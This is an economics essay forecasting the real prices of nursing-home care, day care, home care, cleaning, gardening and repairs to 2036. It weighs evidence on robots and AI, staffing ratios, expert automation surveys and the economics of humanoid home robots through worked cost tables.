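For a later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, the economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, homes that doubled their monitoring robots, from an average of about eight, had 3 percent more care staff, or 1.2 people. Fewer workers left. As robots took over a larger share of some tasks, carers spent more of their effort on what the economists call "human touch" work.

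Residents seem to have benefited from the robots. Pressure sores fell by 26 percent and falls at night by 7 percent, according to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), and staff used restraints less often. However, robots that help residents walk were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more. These are correlations, and homes that buy robots may also be improving their care in other ways.

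None of this lowered residents' fees, because Japan's long-term care insurance sets the same prices for every home, with or without robots. Residents got better care instead. The productivity gain was small in any case. ITIF's figures put it at 2 percent, which would offset less than two years of real pay growth at 1.5 percent a year.

Japan requires long-stay homes to have at least one carer or nurse for every three residents, but they had one for every 1.2. That figure counts part-time workers as full-time, which exaggerates the margin, but it is still wide. The homes could legally have used robots to cut staff, so the legal minimum does not explain why they didn't.

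### A room with four infants per carer

Many American day care centres, by contrast, employ only as many carers as the law requires. Suppose a carer costs a centre $20 an hour and looks after four infants, so that labour costs $5 an hour per infant. If labour is 70 percent of the total cost, an hour of care costs $7.14 per infant.

Suppose the carer spends 5 percent of the day, about half an hour, on paperwork, and software takes over all of it. That time is worth 25 cents per child per hour. But the law requires a minimum number of adults in the room, whatever they are doing, so the centre still has to pay for the whole hour. The infants get a little more attention, and the parents' bill stays the same. The centre saves money only on paperwork that staff do outside the room.

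| Change | Carer's cost per child per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $7.14 |
| Paperwork disappears, ratio stays | $5.00 | $7.14 |
| Paperwork disappears and the centre can cut the hours | $4.75 | −3.5% |
| Five infants per carer | $4.00 | −14% |
| Six infants per carer | $3.33 | −23% |
| No change except a 20% pay rise | $6.00 | +14% |

Even if the centre could cut staff hours by the time saved on paperwork, pay growth of 1.5 percent a year would cancel the gain in about three and a half years. Moving from four infants per carer to five saves four times as much as reducing the paperwork. The table leaves out the cost of any equipment that makes the larger group safe. If that equipment cost 30 percent of the pay it replaced, it would use up 30 cents of the dollar saved.

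Centres also have to staff each room with a whole number of carers. A room of 12 infants needs three carers at a ratio of one to four, and it still needs three at one to five, because two could look after only ten. The centre gets the full saving only if it can add three more infants, which a limit on group size may forbid. At one to six, the same room needs only two carers. A small change in the ratio can therefore leave many centres' costs unchanged, while a slightly larger one can cut them sharply.

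### Whether people will still want human carers

People may keep doing some care work even after machines can do it, because attention from another person is part of what the buyer wants, as Baumol said of class size. If AI makes most other things cheaper, families and governments will have money left over, which they may spend on smaller nursery groups or longer visits to older people. Folbre notes that Baumol later came to a similar view, arguing that productivity gains elsewhere could pay for more of the services people want as they grow richer.

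According to this argument, care becomes more expensive because people choose to buy more human time per child or resident. If so, a forecaster who counts only what machines can do will overestimate the share of care that will be automated. The Japanese homes are some evidence for this argument, since they used the time robots saved to give residents more attention.

Visible automation may put buyers off. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care (2025)* cites German research from 2011 in which older people took robots in a nursing home as a sign that it had too few staff. People may have become used to machines since then.

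One weakness of this argument is that people who want a human carer may not be able to afford one. Taylor Bowley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute, told Pringle that the share of households with more than one income that pay for child care falls every year, most of all among poorer families. Some parents still prefer human care but respond to high prices by staying at home and providing it themselves, which price indexes don't record. For nursing homes, governments largely make the decision, and they may prefer the cheaper option.

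Many people may also prefer a machine for some kinds of help. Being washed or taken to the toilet by a stranger can be humiliating. A bed sensor doesn't wake anyone, unlike a carer who opens the door every two hours to check. A feeding robot can let somebody who would otherwise depend on a carer eat at their own pace.

The evidence for this is stronger for night care than for washing. In the 2024 review, nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but objected to using them for bathing, feeding and companionship. Family carers in a Hungarian survey wanted robots to help with movement and emergency calls but were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. However, both groups give care rather than receive it, and the staff have jobs to protect. A better test would offer older people robot and human help at their real prices and record which they choose.

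If tastes differ, the market may split. A cheaper service with many machines could appear beside the traditional one, as recordings appeared beside concerts.

### Forecasts to 2036

The next table applies the cost formula over ten years, with real pay growing by 1.5 percent a year (16 percent in total) and machines costing 30 percent of the pay they replace today. The labour shares are round assumptions, but an error of ten percentage points in any of them would change the result by less than two points.

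| Service | Labour share | What machines do | Real cost in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day care, ratios unchanged | 70% | Replace 3% of hours | +9% |
| Day care, ratios relaxed | 70% | Replace 20% of hours | −1% |
| Care at home, per hour | 80% | Nothing within the hour | +13% |
| Care at home, per client | 80% | Replace 25% of hours | −4% |
| Nursing home that keeps its staff | 65% | Free 10% of hours for more care | +12% |
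| Nursing home that cuts its staff | 65% | Replace 30% of hours | −6% |

Pay is the input most likely to make these figures wrong. In Germany, which expects a shortage of up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049, median pay in care for older people rose by 61.6 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults (2026)*. Japan also has a severe shortage, but its carers earned little more than the minimum wage in 2017. Where governments fix the fees, a shortage can lead to worse care instead of higher pay. Folbre cites research finding that deaths in American nursing homes rise when unemployment falls, because homes reluctant to pay more run short of staff.

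If former office workers took jobs in child care and pushed real pay there down by 10 percent, day care would cost 7 percent less even without robots. In nursing homes, more job applicants might improve care without changing the price.

If states keep their staffing ratios, the real price of day care will probably rise by 9 to 14 percent by 2036. The lower figure comes from the formula and the higher one from extending the trend since 1990. Better AI alone would hardly change this. The forecast should change if a state lets centres with approved monitoring equipment employ fewer carers per child and the centres then do so. If the law changed but staffing didn't, parents' preferences would be what keeps centres from cutting staff.

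**Care at home.** One carer normally looks after one client, so no staffing ratio applies. Agencies usually charge by the hour, so a sensor that replaces an evening visit reduces the hours a family buys but not the hourly price. That price should follow carers' pay. It would rise by 13 percent on the assumptions in the table, but hardly at all if pay grows as slowly as prices suggest it did between 2005 and 2023. A family's total bill could still fall because it buys fewer hours. The price index will not show this saving, which would appear as a drop in paid hours per client among people who remain at home as long as before.

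Nursing homes have the most work that machines can already do, especially at night, and rules are less of an obstacle than in nurseries. In 2025 Congress suspended a new federal staffing minimum, leaving most limits to the states. Even so, for the next several years the more likely result is the same as in Japan, where homes keep their staff, residents get better care and the cost rises by about 12 percent. How much of that increase families pay depends on Medicaid's rates. The lower figure would become the better forecast if homes with robots start to use fewer paid hours of care per resident per day without more falls or pressure sores. The 2017 Japanese survey did not collect data on hours, so it could not have detected such a change.

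## Forecasting the price of housework, gardening and repairs

Machines have done part of the housework for a century, so housework has a longer record of automation than care does. Washing machines and dishwashers took over much of the work that richer families once paid servants to do. The machines kept getting cheaper while the hourly price of paid help kept rising.

Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, recalls Agatha Christie's remark that she had never expected to be rich enough to own a car or poor enough to have no servants. Research cited in *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that the time people spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell sharply between the 1920s and the 2000s. New appliances and changing habits both contributed.

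Families buy such machines sooner where the people whose time is saved earn more. Only 25 percent of Japanese households had a dishwasher in 2014, compared with 41 percent of British households in 2011. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest this is because Japanese homes are smaller and women's lower pay gives families less reason to save women's time. In Japan, women with higher incomes are more likely to have a dishwasher, but men's incomes make no such difference.

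### Why the price index misses the saving

Suppose a family pays a helper $20 an hour to wash its clothes by hand, which takes four hours a week and costs $80. It then buys a $900 washing machine that lasts ten years. The machine costs a little under $2 a week, plus about $2 for electricity and water. The helper still spends an hour a week loading, hanging and folding, so the weekly cost of washing falls 70 percent, to about $24.

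If the helper's pay then rises to $24 an hour, the price index for domestic services rises by 20 percent. That index tracks the price of an hour of help, and the appliance index tracks the price of appliances such as the washing machine. Neither index includes the saving of more than $50 a week, because neither compares the cost of the machine with the cost of the helper.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the cost of a finished task, such as a week's clean clothes or a mown lawn, by adding the cost of paid help, the machine's cost per task, and the value of the family's own time. The family's time matters because appliances moved some of the work from servants to the family. If a parent takes over the remaining hour of laundry, the family pays less than $4 a week but does an extra hour of unpaid work. Whether that counts as a saving depends on what the hour is worth to them.

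Appliances are now so cheap that they hardly affect the overall consumer price index. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' weights for autumn 2026, major appliances make up 0.06 percent of consumer spending, and gardening and lawn care 0.39 percent. If major appliance prices halved, the index would fall by only 0.03 percent.

Without current official figures for domestic services or repairs to household items, forecasters can collect quotes for a fixed job, such as cleaning a three-bedroom house, and ask how many hours the cleaner will stay. The quotes show the price of the finished job, and the hours show whether machines have taken over any of the work.

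### What experts expected machines to do by now

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 kinds of unpaid household work. For each task, the experts estimated the share of the time spent on it that AI could save within five and ten years. They then saw the group's results and anonymous explanations from those who gave the highest and lowest estimates, and could revise their own estimates.

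| Task | Time saved within five years | Time saved within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
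| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Across all 17 tasks, the experts' average estimate was 27 percent within five years and 39 percent within ten. They thought housework would be easier to automate than care. The instructions had told them to consider only what was technically possible, but most of their explanations for the difference were not technical. For example, they doubted that parents would accept machines looking after their children.

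The five-year forecasts fell due between September 2025 and June 2026. For physical chores, they look reasonable as forecasts of what the best machines can do. In September 2026, the robotics company Figure AI reported a test in 30 homes where its robot had not trained. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing about 56 percent of the tasks, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), an article on when robots will enter Chinese homes. But the forecasts are far too high as a guide to how much time families save, because such robots have barely gone on sale.

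The ten-year averages also hide wide disagreement among the experts. The most pessimistic expert expected machines to save 9 percent of the time on an average task, and the most optimistic expected 72 percent. Most estimates by academics were below 40 percent, but a minority were above 90. The 46 percent average for cleaning therefore partly mixes the views of people who expected household robots to work with those of people who didn't, so it is better to forecast the two cases separately.

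The percentages also cover all the time that people spend on a task, while paid cleaners may mostly do the work that machines don't do. For example, a family with a robot vacuum and a dishwasher might hire someone to scrub the bathroom. The automated share of a cleaner's hours could therefore be well below the experts' figure for cleaning.

### An estimate paid for by Meta

PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) uses these forecasts to estimate what AI could be worth to American households. Meta, which offers its own AI assistant, paid for the study. PwC multiplies the time people spend on unpaid household work by the share that AI could save, and values the result at average wages. It assumes that 40 percent of people will use AI for this work by 2031, up from 11 percent today, and counts only 27 percent of the time they save. The total is up to $330 billion a year, about half of it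 from chores.

The weakest input is the time saved, which PwC puts at 18 to 42 percent, depending on the kind of work. It took these figures from the expert survey. Its 42 percent for shopping matches the average of the experts' two five-year shopping forecasts, and its 24 percent for elder care matches their forecast for looking after an adult. But the experts were forecasting every use of AI, including robots, while PwC's study covers only software that plans, advises and sends reminders.

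PwC assumes that this software cuts the time spent on chores by about 30 percent. Americans spend an average of 101 minutes a day on chores, so it would have to save each user about half an hour a day. An assistant can assign someone to clean the bathroom, but that person still has to do the cleaning. PwC also found in its interviews with carers that hands-off automation had limited value so far, because people had to monitor it and check the results.

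If use stayed at 11 percent, the same method would give about $90 billion. The 27 percent comes from a study of how clinicians would use freed time, and it may be too low for families, who also value extra leisure. PwC's tables are also inconsistent. In one, the savings on shopping and errands are worth $19 billion a year, while the figures for different types of household add up to $45 billion. PwC counts a different share of saved time for each type, but those shares don't vary nearly enough to explain the gap.

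Even a correct total would not be a price forecast, since nobody charges families for the work they do themselves. The study's list of what software can already do, such as planning meals and ordering missing ingredients, is more useful, but little of that is work people hire cleaners to do.

### Home robots at the end of 2026

Robot vacuum cleaners and mops were already the world's best-selling robots by 2020. They clean floors without help but leave dusting and the rest of the kitchen and bathroom cleaning to people. Robot mowers likewise cut grass but don't trim hedges or clear leaves. Both succeed because their makers chose a single task that a simple machine can repeat.

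Humanoid robots are supposed to do the rest. The best-known model for homes is NEO, which 1X sells for $20,000 and plans to rent out for $499 a month. According to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, the rental has a six-month minimum, and the robot moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. Buyers ordered the first year's production within five days of NEO's launch in October 2025, but Oitzman later reported that 1X was using its Californian production line to supply its own research and home tests. 1X promised to deliver the first robots to customers in 2026, but on 3 November of that year Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming".

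1X promises that NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. Owners can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely through chores it doesn't know, according to The Robot Report. NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Engineers had pre-programmed or remotely steered some of the movements in a video of the hands, according to a *Wired* interview cited by 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*.

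Another company, Tau Robotics, sells cleaning by the hour in San Francisco. According to De La Cruz (2026) in *Present-Day Developments*, one customer thought its humanoid did a solid job for $30 an hour, but a person was still controlling it remotely. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a similar price of €26 an hour. Experts told CBS News that wider use would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

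The robot's body is no longer the main expense. Robozaps, a robot seller, lists humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree at $5,900 and $16,000, though they are meant for research and teaching. What these machines lack is the ability to cope with clutter and surprises, which defeated earlier attempts to automate home cleaning, as Frandino (2026) notes in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*

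Several Chinese companies are therefore starting in hotels, where rooms are more alike than homes and robots can train on the same jobs all day. One of them, Zeno, has pairs of robots that make beds. If one robot loses its grip, the other waits. According to 苏, the industry expects robots that fetch things and do simple tidying to reach ordinary homes in three to five years.

### When a robot costs less than a cleaner

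Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts four years and needs $1,000 of upkeep a year. It then costs $6,000 a year, or about $115 a week. If a cleaner charges $35 an hour, the robot must replace 3.3 hours of cleaning a week to cover its cost. Renting NEO also costs about $115 a week. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Weekly cost | Hours of cleaning to replace |
|---|---|---|
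| Original example, or renting at $499 a month | $115 | 3.3 |
| The robot lasts three years | $147 | 4.2 |
| A cleaner charges $25 an hour | $115 | 4.6 |
| A cleaner charges $50 an hour | $115 | 2.3 |
| The owner spends an hour a week helping it, worth $20 | $135 | 3.9 |
| The robot costs $10,000 | $67 | 1.9 |

NEO has a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, so three years is a safer assumption than four for the lifespan of a new kind of machine.

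A robot that attempted six hours' worth of cleaning a week and succeeded as often as Figure's did would replace about 3.4 hours, just enough to break even. But that leaves out the money and time needed to fix its failures, such as a dropped plate or a half-made bed. And a family that hires a cleaner for three hours every two weeks has only 1.5 hours of paid cleaning a week to replace, so buying the robot makes sense only if it also saves time that family members value.

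The same calculation explains why robot vacuums sell so well. A $600 model that lasts four years costs less than $3 a week, so it is worth buying if it saves just five minutes of a cleaner's time each week.

A cleaning firm could share the robot among many homes. If the firm used it 30 hours a week, the robot would cost about $4 an hour, not counting the cost of moving it between customers. A remote operator earning $20 an hour who steers it the whole time would raise the total to $24 an hour, compared with $35 for a human cleaner. If the robot takes two hours to do what the cleaner does in one, the same cleaning costs $48 with the robot and $35 with the cleaner.

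The operator must therefore spend less time steering. If the robot needs steering only a quarter of the time and one operator can look after four robots, an hour of robot work costs $9, and the work a cleaner does in an hour costs $18. At this speed, the robot costs the firm as much as a human cleaner when operators steer about two-thirds of the time.

However, the firm would reach the same $18 if it hired operators in a poorer country for $5 an hour and had them steer the robots all the time. Customers would see no difference, although machines had replaced none of the labour. In the accounting identity, the saving would come from lower pay, much as it does when immigration lowers the price of cleaning. It would also be a one-time drop, because operators' pay would then rise over time like other people's. A low price for robot cleaning is therefore weak evidence of automation unless the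 company discloses how many robots each operator handles.

### Repairs and the demand for technicians

Repairs vary more than cleaning, and the technician often has to find the fault before mending it. AI may help with the diagnosis. But Danco, who works for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI could make air-conditioner repairs more expensive. Data centres need cooling, so the companies building them compete with households for technicians. If a technician can earn $150 an hour at a data centre, a homeowner has to match it. Plumbing could also become more expensive, because some apprentices would train in air conditioning instead.

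Suppose a repair takes two hours, including half an hour to find the fault. Labour costs $75 an hour, and parts, the van and the office cost $100, for a total of $250. If AI halves the time needed to find the fault, the repair costs $231. If data-centre demand then raises technicians' pay by 20 percent, it costs about $258, more than the original $250. A pay rise of about 14 percent is enough to cancel the saving.

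The $150 is Danco's illustration, and the essay contains no wage data. If the argument is right, air-conditioning technicians' pay should be rising faster than that of workers data centres have little use for, such as car mechanics, and the gap should be widest near the building sites. Higher air-conditioning repair bills alone would not confirm the argument, because car repair prices have also been outpacing inflation.

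The effect could also reverse. Data-centre building raises technicians' pay only while it draws more of them away from household work or keeps those it has. If construction slows, some will return to household work, and new technicians will have trained in the meantime.

Danco also expects governments to protect jobs by requiring a person to perform or approve some tasks. If software did everything else, that person could become a very expensive bottleneck. This is most likely where few people may legally do the remaining work. Without such a rule, AI could instead lower pay. Software that finds the fault and explains each step would let less experienced workers do the repair, so more people could compete for the job.

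Some faults may not need a repair visit. PwC describes software that interprets an appliance's error code or a recording of a noisy car, then suggests a simple adjustment or a professional repair. Suppose half of all visits are for easy problems and cost $150, and the other half cost $350, so the average bill is $250. If AI lets households solve half of the easy problems themselves, the average bill rises to $283, although households spend 15 percent less on visits in total. An index that follows the price of a given repair would show no change.

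Households can also replace a broken item instead of repairing it. Danco repeats Andreessen's joke that covering a hole in the wall with a television is probably cheaper than having the wall mended. Where a new appliance costs little more than a repair, technicians cannot raise their prices much without losing work. This limit is weaker for wiring, pipes and walls, which are harder to replace.

### Forecasts to 2036

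The next table uses the cost formula with the same pay and machine-cost assumptions as for care, except that pay rises faster in the last row. The labour shares are again round figures. The 46 percent for cleaning and 40 percent for gardening are the experts' ten-year forecasts, with five extra years for the robots to arrive.

| Service | Labour share | What happens | Real cost in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
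| Cleaning, per hour of a person's work | 80% | Machines replace nothing within the hour | +13% |
| Cleaning, per finished home | 80% | Robots replace 46% of hours | −19% |
| Gardening | 65% | Mowers replace 10% of hours | +5% |
| Gardening | 65% | Robots replace 40% of hours | −12% |
| Repairs, per job | 60% | AI saves 10% of hours | +4% |
| Repairs, per job | 60% | AI saves 10% of hours and pay rises by 40% | +17% |

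The real price of an hour of a cleaner's time will probably rise by 5 to 13 percent. The lower figure comes from extending the price trend for domestic help since 1997, and the higher one from assuming that cleaners' pay keeps up with a 1.5 percent annual rise. Robots could hold the price down by taking some of the cleaners' customers, but they would not make cleaners more productive in their remaining hours.

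The cost of a clean home is more likely to fall, if robots learn to clean bathrooms and kitchens as well as floors. Hotels should provide the first sign, because they clean similar rooms every day and can count the paid minutes per room. If hotels that use robots cut those minutes by a third or more, without just shifting the work to remote operators, the 19 percent fall becomes a reasonable forecast for homes a few years later.

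As with robotaxi fares, customers might not receive the saving while robots are scarce. But few rules protect cleaning firms from competition, and households can buy their own robots, so most of the saving should eventually reach customers.

Machines can already mow lawns, but they can't yet prune, weed and clear up. If a $1,500 robot mower lasts five years and a gardener charges $50 a visit, the mower pays for itself by saving six visits a year. The gardener still has to drive out to trim the hedges, so the price of a visit may not fall even if the household's yearly bill does. Until machines can do the other jobs too, the better forecast is that the price of the same work will rise by about 5 percent in real terms. It could fall sooner if immigrant workers return, because their loss helped raise the price in 2025.

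Over the next few years, technicians' pay will affect repair prices more than AI will. The real cost of a typical job should rise by about 4 percent by 2036 if that pay grows at its usual rate, and by much more if data centres keep competing to hire technicians. A robot that could open up a wall and replace a pipe would change that forecast. Making beds in unfamiliar homes is much easier, but Figure's robot still failed at more than two-fifths of its tasks.
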